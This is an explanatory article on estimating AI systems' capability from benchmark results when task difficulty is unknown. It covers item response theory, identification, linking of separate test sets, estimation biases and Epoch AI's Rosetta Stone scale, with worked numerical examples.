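# Inferring an AI system's capability when the difficulty of its tasks is not observed

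## What a success rate says about capability, and what it leaves open

Evaluators usually describe what an AI system can do by its success rate, the share of a set of tasks that it completes correctly. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs or errands on the web, and a standard set of tasks is called a benchmark. The success rate depends on the system's ability, but also on how difficult the tasks are and on the instructions, tools and computing time that the testers supply. If these other factors change between tests and nobody has measured the change, the same success rate could reflect many different levels of ability.

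A mark of 70 on this year's school exam may reflect different knowledge from a 70 on last year's, because one exam may have been harder. Psychometricians, who measure mental abilities with tests, have worked on this problem for over a century, and AI evaluators now borrow their methods. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that benchmark scores are inferences, although they look like measurements. Anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability already relies on some theory of what capability is and how it shows up in a test.

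### The basic terms

*Performance* is the successes, failures or scores that testers observe. *Capability*, written θ (theta), is the unobserved level of ability that, with task difficulty and deployment context, determines how often a system succeeds. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates the difference with mazes. If a program gets out of 70% of a batch of mazes, that percentage measures its performance. The largest maze it can reliably solve is closer to a capability, since it doesn't depend on which mazes are in the batch. Burden grants that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but neither may be much good if the mazes were trivially easy.

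*Task difficulty* (b) is the capability a system needs for a 50% chance of success at a task. If a program escapes 20-by-20 mazes half the time, the difficulty of such a maze equals the program's capability.

*Deployment context* is everything that affects the result other than the model and the task. It includes the wording of the prompt, the tools, the scoring rule, the inference budget (how much computation the model may spend on a task) and the scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps). *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a small language model, scored 21.85% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 32.95% with the OpenHands scaffold.

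Percentages make an awkward unit for capability. As *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, a rise from 98% to 100% does not reflect the same underlying gain as a rise from 50% to 52%. The *logit*, which is the logarithm of the odds of success, stretches the ends of the scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% has a logit of 0, a rate of 70% has 0.85 and a rate of 90% has 2.20. Going from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 logits, while going from 97% to 99% adds 1.12. The Rasch model, which bears the name of Georg Rasch, expresses capability and difficulty in this unit and assumes that only the gap between them matters:

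logit(probability of success) = θ − b

When ability θ equals difficulty b, the chance of success is 50%, as the definition of difficulty requires. The Rasch model is the simplest form of item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that explain each success or failure by the test-taker's ability and the item's properties.

The data for such models come as a *response matrix*, a table with a row for each system, a column for each task, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for success or failure. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, imagine 100 language models that all answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Real matrices also have empty cells, because not every system attempts every task. A leaderboard keeps only the average of each row, which Truong and Koyejo call scoring. They reserve "measuring" for cases in which the number corresponds to an underlying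 property in a way people understand, just as people understand why mercury rises in a thermometer.

### Seventy out of a hundred, twice

Suppose a developer tests a system on 100 tasks and it solves 70. Months later, the developer tests a new version on 100 different tasks in the same deployment context, and it also solves 70. Has the system improved?

In the simplest case, all the tasks within a set are equally hard. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so let the first set have difficulty 0. The old version's capability is then logit(0.70), or 0.85. If the second set is as hard as the first, the new version also has a capability of 0.85.

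If the second set is one logit harder, so that b = 1, the Rasch model gives 0.85 = θ − 1, and the new version's ability is 1.85. It would have solved about 86% of the first set, since 1/(1 + e^(−1.85)) is about 0.86. The old version would have solved only about 46% of the second set. If the second set is instead one logit easier than the first, the new version's ability is −0.15, and the system has got worse.

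The two scores cannot distinguish among these cases because no column of the response matrix contains results from both versions. The matrix has two rows and 200 columns, with the old version's results in one half of the columns and the new version's in the other half.

Knowing the average difficulty of the second set would still not be enough to convert a score into a capability, because the conversion depends on the whole spread of difficulties. Suppose half the tasks have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, so the average is 0, as in the first set. A system at 0.85 would solve about 95% of the easy half and 24% of the hard half, or 59% overall. To reach 70%, the new version would need a capability of about 1.7. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which two hypothetical benchmarks with different items yield the same score for the same model. *Your Benchmark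 Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a spread of tasks along a difficulty scale.

### Identification and estimation

Any run of 100 tasks involves luck. A system whose long-run success rate is 70% might solve 65 tasks in one run and 74 in another. From a single result of 70, the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate is about 61% to 79%, or roughly 0.4 to 1.3 in logits. *Estimation* concerns how precisely the available data determine a value, and here more data help. With 10,000 tasks and the same success rate, the interval narrows to 0.80 to 0.89 logits.

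*Identification* concerns whether unlimited data of the same kind would settle the value, under stated assumptions. The economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished it from statistical inference in 1949. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, quotes his method, which is to imagine that the investigator already knows the exact probability distribution behind the observations and then to look at what remains open. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe identification analysis as explaining what there is to learn from data, while statistical inference covers how to learn it. They formally define a quantity as identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with what the investigator knows.

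The new version fails that test. Suppose the developer runs it on a million tasks like those in the second set and measures a 70% success rate with almost no sampling error. This fixes the gap θ − b at 0.85, but every pair with that gap remains possible, including θ = 0.85 with b = 0, θ = 1.85 with b = 1, and θ = 5.85 with b = 5. A developer who assumes b = 0 can report a capability of 0.85 with a very narrow interval, which accounts for sampling error but not for a mistaken b. If the tasks are one logit harder than assumed, the reported capability is off by more than twenty times the half-width of the 10,000-task interval.

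Manski's example is a survey that some people do not answer. A bigger sample includes more people who answer, but also more who don't, and the average among those who don't stays unknown however large the survey gets. He writes that collecting more data of the same kind does not solve such a problem, but better data can reduce it.

The effect of a question's phrasing, like task difficulty, can be impossible to separate from capability. Jo and Wilson prove this for benchmark questions whose wordings are not independent samples of the ways people might ask them. In that case, adding any constant c to a model's ability on a question and subtracting c from the effect of the phrasing leaves the distribution of results unchanged.

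### Two meanings of "capability"

Some disagreements about capability would survive even if everyone knew how hard the tasks were, because people use the word for two different things.

Capability may mean how often a system succeeds in one fixed, stated context, with a given prompt, scaffold and budget. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability similarly, as a model's stable performance pattern across structured evaluation conditions. In this sense, Qwen3.5-9B-Base has one capability with SWE-agent and another with OpenHands, and there is no fact about which is the true one. A firm about to install a system with a particular set of tools mostly needs to know its capability in this sense.

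Capability may also mean the best success that anyone could obtain from the model under any reasonable context. This meaning matters more to someone worried about misuse, since an attacker can replace the scaffold. Cognitive scientists have a related notion, competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define it as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under fair testing conditions". They describe models that fail a problem when allowed to produce only a little text before answering but solve it when allowed to produce more. In their view, it is premature to conclude from the failure that the model lacks the competence.

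Testers can directly observe how often a system succeeds in a fixed context, but they can only establish a lower bound on the best success rate it could achieve, because nobody tries every reasonable context. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers a single simple scaffold, therefore presents its results as a conservative lower bound on what broadly reproducible methods of using more computation can achieve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, also treats its published figures as conservative lower bounds.

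Suppose, in the example of the two 70s, that both sets are equally hard and that the new version solves 80 tasks instead of 70 with a better scaffold. Its capability in the fixed-context sense is 0.85 with the original scaffold and 1.39 with the better one. In the best-obtainable sense, its capability is at least 1.39, luck aside, and nobody knows how much higher. The old version might have gained as much from the better scaffold, or nothing. What counts as "reasonable" is also debatable. A scaffold that makes a thousand attempts at each task and submits the best one may qualify for some purposes and not for others.

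### Four answers to the problem

**Difficulty can be estimated from many systems' results.** Suppose a third system attempts both sets and solves 60 tasks in the first and 36 in the second. The logit of its success rate drops by about one, which suggests that the second set is about one logit harder and that the new version's capability is near 1.85. Placing different task sets on one scale through shared systems or shared tasks is known as linking. With a large response matrix, IRT software does this for all systems and tasks at once. One collection that Truong and Koyejo use has 4,416 language models and 21,176 questions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits one capability number for each combination of model and scaffold and one difficulty number for each task. The method assumes that the sets have enough systems or tasks in common to connect them, and that a task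 which is harder for the systems in the matrix is harder to the same degree for the system in question. Other influences can also affect the fitted numbers. For example, a strict scoring rule can make tasks look more difficult, and a good scaffold can make a model look more capable.

**Human completion time can be used to measure difficulty,** without results from any other AI system. Suppose skilled workers need 30 minutes for a typical task in the first set and two hours for one in the second, and each doubling of human time makes a task half a logit harder for an AI system. The second set is then two doublings, or one logit, harder, which again puts the new version at 1.85. METR reports its results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The approach assumes that tasks which take people longer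 are also harder for AI systems, and that the assumed increase in difficulty per doubling holds for the tasks and systems being compared.

One approach is to have raters score how much each task requires of particular capabilities. A statistical model then estimates the capability levels that would produce the observed pattern of successes and failures. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) proposes this kind of inference from annotated task features. If the second set has higher ratings than the first, a score of 70 on it points to more capability, but how much more depends on what one step of the rating scale is worth in logits. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) explains that a single system's results cannot distinguish a steeper scale from a greater capability, so its model uses one slope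 for every capability. It also uses one baseline for all systems. In synthetic experiments, this raised the correlation between the true and recovered overall levels from 0.12 to 0.98. The approach assumes that the ratings capture what makes tasks hard for the AI system, and that fixed values such as these suit every system.

**One option is to claim only an order or a range.** If the developer is sure only that the second set is no easier than the first, it can report that the new version is at least as capable as the old one, luck aside, but not by how much. If the second set is between zero and one logit harder, the new version's capability is between 0.85 and 1.85 logits, and it would solve between 70% and 86% of the first set. This is partial identification, in which data and assumptions confine a quantity to a range without fixing one value. It still assumes that the bounds on difficulty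 are right, and tighter bounds are harder to defend. Manski calls the general pattern the Law of Decreasing Credibility, by which stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. If the developer assumes nothing about the second set's difficulty, the range covers the entire scale.

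## Conditions under which capability can be identified

Each of the four answers adds an assumption or a measurement to a table of successes and failures. How much each must add depends on what can be learned from the table alone. Psychometricians worked out most of what can be learned from such tables from the 1960s onwards, using them to study people who sit exams, and their results also apply to AI systems.

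### The Rasch and two-parameter formulas

Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. Written as a probability instead of a logit, it reads, for system i and task j:

P(i solves j) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns logits back into probabilities. Allan Birnbaum's two-parameter model, from 1968, also gives each task a discrimination αⱼ:

P(i solves j) = σ(αⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

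Discrimination, or slope, is how steeply the chance of success rises with capability. A system whose capability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time if the slope is 0.5, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. The Rasch model is the special case in which every slope equals 1.

The two-parameter formula can treat a whole benchmark as a single task, with the benchmark's score replacing the probability of success. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way. The slope then depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they vary widely, the score rises slowly as capability increases.

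Both models also assume local independence, meaning that once capability and the tasks' properties are given, the result on one task carries no information about the result on another. *Item Response Theory*, a review of the field by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), lists this among the basic assumptions. *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation by Stanford AIMS Lab, gives a common way for it to fail, when several questions refer to the same reading passage.

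### One system on its own

A system's probability of solving a task, p, can differ from task to task. If a developer runs the system once on each of a very large number of tasks and it solves half of them, the success rate reveals only the average p, because each attempt produces just a 1 or a 0. The system might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might be certain to solve half the tasks and certain to fail the rest.

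A second attempt at each task separates these two cases. If every p is 50%, the system succeeds twice on 25% of the tasks. If half the tasks are certain and half are hopeless, it succeeds twice on 50% of them. Suppose the developer finds 40%. The chance of two successes on a task is p², so 40% is the average of p², and the variance of the p's follows:

variance = average of p² − (average of p)² = 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15

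In one spread with this variance, p is about 89% for half the tasks and about 11% for the other half, but other spreads fit too. A third attempt at each task adds the average of p³, which rules out some of these spreads. With many attempts at each task, the developer learns each task's p separately.

In the Rasch model, success rates of 89% and 11% correspond to gaps θ − b between capability and difficulty of about 2.06 and −2.06 logits. The developer therefore knows that the hard half is about 4.1 logits harder than the easy half. But as with the new version's 70%, repeated attempts determine only the gaps, so the developer still can't separate the system's capability from the average difficulty of the tasks.

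Human testing cannot provide even this much, because people remember questions they have seen before. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a language model without memory between sessions can answer the same question many times. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, caution that answers from separate sessions may not be independent and that querying one model repeatedly does not create additional test-takers. The arithmetic above assumes independent answers. If the developer switches off random sampling and the system repeats its first answer exactly, it succeeds twice on 50% of the tasks, and every task appears to have a success probability of either 0 or 1.

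### Many systems and the choice of scale

The Rasch model describes the 20,000 success probabilities of twenty systems on 1,000 tasks with 1,020 numbers, a capability θ for each system and a difficulty b for each task. The data determine the differences between capabilities but not their absolute values, because each predicted probability depends only on θ − b. Adding 5 to all twenty capabilities and all 1,000 difficulties therefore changes no prediction.

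The two-parameter model has a further freedom. Take a system with capability 2 on a benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 1.5. Its expected score is σ(1.5), or 82%. If capability becomes 20, difficulty 10 and the slope 0.15, the score is still σ(1.5). Takayama and Shimizu write the shift and the rescaling as one transformation, which in the present notation is:

θ* = (θ − m)/s,  b* = (b − m)/s,  α* = sα

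The number m can be anything, and s can be any positive number. (A negative s would also preserve the predictions, but it would turn the scale upside down, so that better systems had lower numbers.)

The transformation contains two free numbers, so fixing two values determines it. Suppose an analyst sets one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Keeping the difficulty at 0 requires m = 0, and keeping the slope at 1 requires s = 1. The capability of every system that took this benchmark is then the logit of its score. Ho and colleagues anchor their scale this way. Chen and colleagues describe the more usual psychometric choice, which is to give the test-takers' abilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Both choices lead to the same predicted scores. The second is inconvenient for AI because new systems arrive every month and usually change the group's mean and spread, which shifts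 the capability numbers of older systems that have not changed.

Since the zero is arbitrary, a system at 2 is not "twice as capable" as a system at 1. Adding 10 to the scale would make them 12 and 11. Stanford AIMS Lab compares the scale to degrees Celsius, on which only differences are meaningful. In the Rasch model, a system one logit above another has 2.72 times the odds of success on every task. In the two-parameter model, this factor depends on the task's slope, so the unit of capability depends partly on the analyst's choice of model.

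The data also do not determine the spacing between systems. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) studies scores of how exposed occupations are to AI, and shows that an increasing transformation common to all the scores cannot be distinguished from a relabelling of the hidden variable. In the Rasch model, one could replace capability θ with θ′ = e^θ and difficulty b with b′ = e^b, so that the chance of success becomes θ′/(θ′ + b′). Every prediction stays the same, but systems evenly spaced at 0, 1 and 2 move to 1, 2.7 and 7.4.

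Stanford AIMS Lab draws on measurement theory for a way to check whether results support an evenly spaced scale. Suppose system 1 does at least as well on task 2 as system 2 does on task 1, and system 2 does at least as well on task 3 as system 3 does on task 2. If success depends only on capability minus difficulty, θ − b, then system 1 must do at least as well on task 3 as system 3 does on task 1. Testers can estimate the success rates from repeated attempts and look for violations larger than chance would produce. If they find any, no single curve relating success to θ − b fits the table of results, though the systems may still have a consistent order.

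### Linking separate sets of results

Whether two systems share a scale depends on which systems attempted which tasks. The attempts can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every system and task and a line for every attempt. If the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots, the Rasch model's capabilities and difficulties can only be shifted together, all by the same amount. If the graph is in two separate pieces, an analyst can add 5 to every capability and difficulty in one piece without changing the model's predictions for any recorded attempt. The data therefore can't place systems from different pieces on the same scale.

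In the example of the two 70s, the old and new versions attempted different sets of tasks, so the picture has two separate pieces. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of the textbook, describes a more extreme case from METR's study of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. In the early round, 16 developers worked on 246 software issues, but no two developers worked on the same issue. The picture therefore has a separate piece for each developer, and we cannot tell from the results whether one developer was more able or just had easier issues.

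An analyst can hide this problem by accident. Many programs set the average difficulty to zero, which is a harmless convention within one connected set of tasks. But an analyst who does this separately for two unconnected sets is assuming that both are equally hard on average, and the two scores of 70 then give equal capability estimates only because of that assumption.

In the Rasch model, one shared task or one shared system is enough to connect two sets of results, apart from sampling error. The two-parameter model needs more, and a shared benchmark helps more than a shared system. Suppose two laboratories test different systems and have only benchmark X in common. Setting X's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the shift and scale of capability for both laboratories. Each system that took X then has a capability equal to the logit of its score on X. Those capabilities determine the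 slopes and difficulties of the other benchmarks, as long as at least two systems of different capability took each one.

Now suppose only a system is shared. In the case of the two 70s, a third system solved 60 tasks in the first set and 36 in the second. Treat each set as one benchmark, and give the first difficulty 0 and slope 1. The third system's capability is then 0.41 and the old version's is 0.85. On the second set, the new version's 70% is 1.42 logits above the third system's 36%. How much capability that represents depends on the second set's slope:

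| Slope of the second set | New version's capability | Compared with the old version (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | higher |
| 2 | 1.12 | higher |
| 4 | 0.76 | lower |

All three rows fit the results perfectly. With one shared system, the analyst cannot even tell which version is better without assuming something about the slope.

A fourth system that attempts both sets can identify the second set's slope, provided its capability differs from the third's. Suppose it solves 80 tasks in the first set. It should then solve about 60 in the second set if the slope there is 1, and about 80 if the slope is 2. A fourth system that solved 60 tasks in the first set would not help, because it should solve 36 in the second set whatever the slope. In practice, two shared systems of nearly equal capability help little more, since sampling error can exceed the small difference between them.

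Chen and colleagues note that linking happens automatically when an analyst fits all the results together and the task sets overlap enough. The PISA school surveys depend on this, because each pupil answers only some of the questions.

With a finite table, connection alone does not guarantee a finite best estimate. In the Rasch model, a system that has solved every task it attempted has no such estimate, because a higher capability always fits slightly better. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) attributes the exact condition for a unique best estimate to work by Fischer and Haberman in the 1970s. If a success counts as a win for the system and a failure as a win for the task, then for every split of all the systems and tasks into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other.

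### Two systems on the same tasks

When two systems attempt the same tasks, an analyst can find the gap between their capabilities without knowing any of the difficulties. Let A and B attempt a task of difficulty b. The chance that A alone solves it is the chance that A succeeds times the chance that B fails, and the chance that B alone solves it is the reverse. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of their odds:

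P(only A) / P(only B) = e^(θA − b) / e^(θB − b) = e^(θA − θB)

The difficulty has cancelled. It follows that, among tasks that exactly one of them solves, A's share is:

P(only A) / (P(only A) + P(only B)) = σ(θA − θB)

The next table shows this for system A, with capability 1, and system B, with capability 0. Their success rates change greatly from row to row, but A's share does not.

| Difficulty | A succeeds | B succeeds | Only A | Only B | A's share of tasks with one solver |
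|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 73.1% |

Suppose system A solves 146 tasks that system B fails, and B solves 54 that A fails. A solved 73% of the tasks that only one system solved, so the estimated gap in capability is ln(146/54), or 0.99 logits, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.31. Tasks that both or neither solved do not enter the calculation. The estimate is therefore the same whether there were 400 tasks in all or 2,000, although A's success rate would be 23 percentage points higher than B's in the first case and less than 5 points higher in the second.

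The developer with the two scores of 70 can measure the improvement from the old version to the new one by running the old version on the new tasks too, if it is still available. The absolute level of each version still depends on where the scale's zero is set.

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. People also use it to rate chess players and chatbots. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, cancel ability instead of difficulty. They pair one test-taker's results on different tasks, which leaves the difference between the tasks' difficulties.

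The result holds for any distribution of task difficulties, so testers may choose hard or easy tasks. It assumes that the Rasch model holds for both systems, and this assumption can fail in several ways.

Slopes may differ between tasks. On a task with slope α, A's share is σ(α(θA − θB)), so a gap of one unit gives A a share of 62% on tasks with slope 0.5 and 88% on tasks with slope 2. The better system still has the larger share, but the size of the estimated gap depends on which tasks the testers used. If A is better at mathematics and B at programming, which system has the larger share also depends on the mix of tasks.

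Guessing is another weakness of multiple-choice tests. Suppose both systems can guess the right answer to any question 25% of the time. On tasks of difficulty 4, A's share of the tasks that only one system solved then drops from 73% to 53%, and a true gap of 1 logit appears to be 0.11. This happens because most of those correct answers are lucky guesses, which B makes nearly as often as A.

The two systems' results must also be independent given the task's difficulty. Ambiguous wording that lowers both systems' logits equally does not bias the estimated gap, because it cancels along with the difficulty, but other kinds of dependence do. If B succeeded only when A did in the middle row of the table, their success rates would still be 50.0% and 26.9%, but B would never succeed alone, and the estimated gap would be infinite. This might happen if B were a weakened copy of A. Dependence between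 tasks can also make the confidence interval too narrow. If the 200 tasks that only one system solved come from a handful of software projects, they contain less information than 200 unrelated tasks.

### Why joint estimation inflates the gap

Joint maximum likelihood estimates capabilities and difficulties together by searching for the values that make the observed table most probable. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching text, traces the method to Birnbaum and describes how the software alternates between estimating the test-takers' abilities with the task parameters held fixed and estimating the task parameters with the abilities held fixed.

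With two systems and many tasks, the method gives twice the true gap. The arithmetic is short enough to follow by hand:

1. If both systems solve a task, the best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity, at which both are certain to succeed. If neither solves it, the best-fitting difficulty is plus infinity. Either way the task has no influence on the estimated capabilities.
2. If exactly one solves a task, the best-fitting difficulty is the one at which the expected number of successes is 1. It lies halfway between the two estimated capabilities.
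3. At that difficulty, A's fitted chance of success is σ((θA − θB)/2), because A is only half the gap above the task.
4. The software chooses capabilities for which A's fitted success rate on these tasks matches the observed share.

If A solved 146 of the 200 tasks that only one system solved, half the gap must equal 0.99, so the estimated gap is 1.99. The paired formula gives a gap of 0.99 from the same data.

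The mistake is treating the halfway difficulty as if it were known in advance. If a task's difficulty were halfway between the systems' capabilities, A would solve it with probability σ((θA − θB)/2) before anyone saw the results. But the software assigns this difficulty because exactly one system solved the task, and among such tasks A's share is σ(θA − θB).

Adding more tasks does not remove this error. Each new task brings a new unknown difficulty and only two results from which to estimate it, so even a million tasks would give a very precise but wrong estimate. Statisticians call the difficulties incidental parameters because they are not of interest in themselves and their number grows with the data. Neyman and Scott described the general problem in 1948. Glas explains in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that in exam research, the parameters that grow in number are the test-takers' abilities.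 In AI evaluation, they are often the task difficulties because, as Takayama and Shimizu observe, testers may have few distinct models compared with the number of questions.

Winsteps is a program that uses joint estimation, and its makers' page *JMLE is inconsistent!* concedes the inconsistency but argues that the bias is inconsequential for most datasets and easy to correct in the rest. This is fair for large, well-filled tables. If n systems attempt every task, the estimated gaps are too large by a factor of roughly n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two systems, 1.25 for five and 1.05 for twenty. Chen and colleagues likewise report that joint estimates of the Rasch model become accurate when the numbers of test-takers and tasks both grow at suitable rates. The defence is weaker for a leaderboard with hundreds of systems but only two or three results for most tasks, because the bias depends on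 how many systems attempted each task rather than on the total number of systems.

### Conditional and marginal likelihood

Conditional maximum likelihood extends the paired comparison to any number of systems. For each task, the analyst takes as given *how many* systems solved it and uses only the information about *which* ones did. If exactly one of three systems solved a task, the chance that it was A is:

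e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB + e^θC)

The difficulty cancels because it would multiply every term by e^(−b). With two systems, the expression reduces to σ(θA − θB). In the example, the estimated gap is 0.99. As the number of tasks grows, the estimate approaches the true gap, because a new task no longer adds an unknown. Erling Andersen developed the method around 1970.

In the Rasch model, conditioning on the number of systems that solved a task removes that task's difficulty, because this number contains all the information in the table about the difficulty. If slopes vary between tasks, conditioning still removes the difficulty but not the slope, so each task again adds an unknown parameter. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the method to models in the Rasch family. Yang and Ma add that the method is known to have numerical problems when many cells of the table are empty.

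Yang and Ma's own method avoids this. To apply it to comparing systems, the analyst would randomly pair the systems that attempted each task, keep the pairs in which exactly one succeeded, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the wins. No result belongs to more than one pair, so the comparisons stay independent. Random pairing discards some information, and Yang and Ma recover part of it by repeating the procedure with new pairs and averaging. A task that only one system attempted contributes nothing, because it holds no information about the gap between systems.

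Marginal maximum likelihood deals with the unknown difficulties by assuming that they come from some distribution f. The analyst no longer estimates each task's difficulty and instead averages over all the values it might have. For two systems, the chance that A solves a task and B does not becomes:

P(A solves, B fails) = ∫ σ(θA − b) (1 − σ(θB − b)) f(b) db

If the difficulties follow a normal distribution f with mean 0, the only unknowns are the two capabilities and the spread of the difficulties, however many tasks there are. The method also works when slopes vary, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the most common choice in modern psychometrics.

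The method relies on assuming a good distribution f, which Yang and Ma count as its drawback. For the Rasch model the risk is limited, because analysts can leave the shape of f open. Researchers working on exams in the 1980s and 1990s showed that the estimates are then still consistent under suitable conditions. Chen and colleagues report that Haberman extended the analysis in 2005 and found that this result does not carry over to the two-parameter model. In that model, the estimates may depend partly on the assumed distribution.

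Standard software usually applies f to the test-takers instead of the tasks. This makes more sense for thousands of pupils drawn from a school population than for thirty language models, several of which may be versions of one another. Takayama and Shimizu stress that such models are not a random sample. A reasonable rule is to use conditional likelihood or random pairing when there are few systems and the slopes look similar, and marginal likelihood when the slopes look different. Joint estimation is defensible when many systems have attempted every task.

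### When empty cells do no harm

All these methods use only the filled cells of the response matrix. This is valid if, given the recorded results, whether a cell is empty does not depend on the result it would have held.

Random assignment satisfies this condition. *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) considers exams in which each student receives a small random selection of the questions, and proves that Rasch estimates are consistent even though most cells are empty. Adaptive testing, in which software picks harder questions after correct answers, is also acceptable for marginal likelihood, because the choice of question depends on earlier answers that are in the table.

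How to handle missing results is less clear when they are related to capability. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that grows over time. Its table covers 72 models and 1,055 problems and is 88.8% full. Older models attempted only the 713 or 880 problems then available, while newer models, which tend to be more capable, attempted all of them, so average scores are not comparable. Conditional likelihood can still ignore the empty cells because it requires no assumption about how capable the older models are as a group. A marginal analysis that draws all 72 capabilities from a single distribution cannot safely ignore them, because they belong mostly to weaker models. Giving older and newer models separate distributions addresses this problem.

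No method can ignore missing results when the results themselves affected which ones were recorded. Suppose a system solves 50 of 100 equally hard tasks, and its developer leaves out half the failures, perhaps by discarding runs that crashed. That leaves 50 successes and 25 failures, so the success rate appears to be 67% and the estimated capability is 0.69 logits too high. To correct the estimate, an analyst needs a record of every attempt, including unscored ones, or some knowledge of how users and benchmark builders choose which tasks to run.

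## Estimating difficulty from the results of many systems

A statistical model can estimate task difficulty and system capability together, because tasks that capable systems fail are probably hard and systems that solve hard tasks are probably capable. This method uses results that developers and benchmark builders have already published, so it requires no human timings or expert ratings. It also measures how hard tasks are for AI systems, which determines how often they succeed. A task's difficulty for people may be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI systems.

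The method can also compare systems that never took the same test. Any one benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. The far stronger o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. If enough systems between these extremes have taken overlapping benchmarks, an analyst can combine the narrow ranges into one wide scale.

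### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho and colleagues call their method a Rosetta Stone. It applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C stands for capability (θ) and D for difficulty (b). The data come from Epoch AI, the research organisation that led the work, and cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks. There are 1,324 scores, so about four in five model-benchmark pairs have none. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings, and others from outside sources, which often don't. When a model had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, the researchers kept the highest. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the benchmarks to one another.

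The fit then takes a few seconds:

1. The software sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. It adjusts these numbers to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. A penalty with a strength of 0.1 adds a cost that grows with the square of the fitted values, which discourages extreme ones.
3. WinoGrande serves as the anchor. Its slope stays at 1, and the researchers shift all capabilities and difficulties so that its difficulty is 0.

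On the resulting scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40, GPT-4 has 1.60, GPT-4o has 1.77 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. Ho and colleagues admit that a number such as 2.65 means little by itself, and suggest interpreting it by comparison with familiar models. For example, o1-mini at its high setting is above GPT-4 by about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The most capable models at each date improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with the same slope as WinoGrande, a gain of that size would raise a score from 50% to 63%. The fit uses no release dates or training information, so it does not assume the steady rise over time. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is about four months of progress at this rate.

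Growth may also have accelerated. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend's slope to change once, the best-fitting change came in spring 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. This is weak evidence, because their procedure also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

### Two systems with no benchmark in common

The method joins two tests through models that have scores on both. For example, Epoch AI lists results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set modelled on an American mathematics competition. In that list, Llama 2-70B has a score only on GSM8K and o1-mini only on harder tests, but two other models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME.

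| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | not listed |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| o1-mini (high) | not listed | 47% |

With GSM8K as the anchor, a system's capability is the logit of its GSM8K score. This gives 0.85 for Llama 2-70B, 1.52 for Llama 3.1-8B and 2.31 for GPT-4o mini.

On OTIS Mock AIME, the logits of the two connecting models are −3.48 and −2.59. The logit rises by 0.89 while capability rises by 0.80, so the slope of this harder test is about 1.1. Given GPT-4o mini's score of 7%, the test's difficulty is about 4.6. o1-mini scored 47%, just under half, so its capability is slightly below that difficulty, at about 4.5. The two models that share no test are therefore 3.7 units apart on the same scale.

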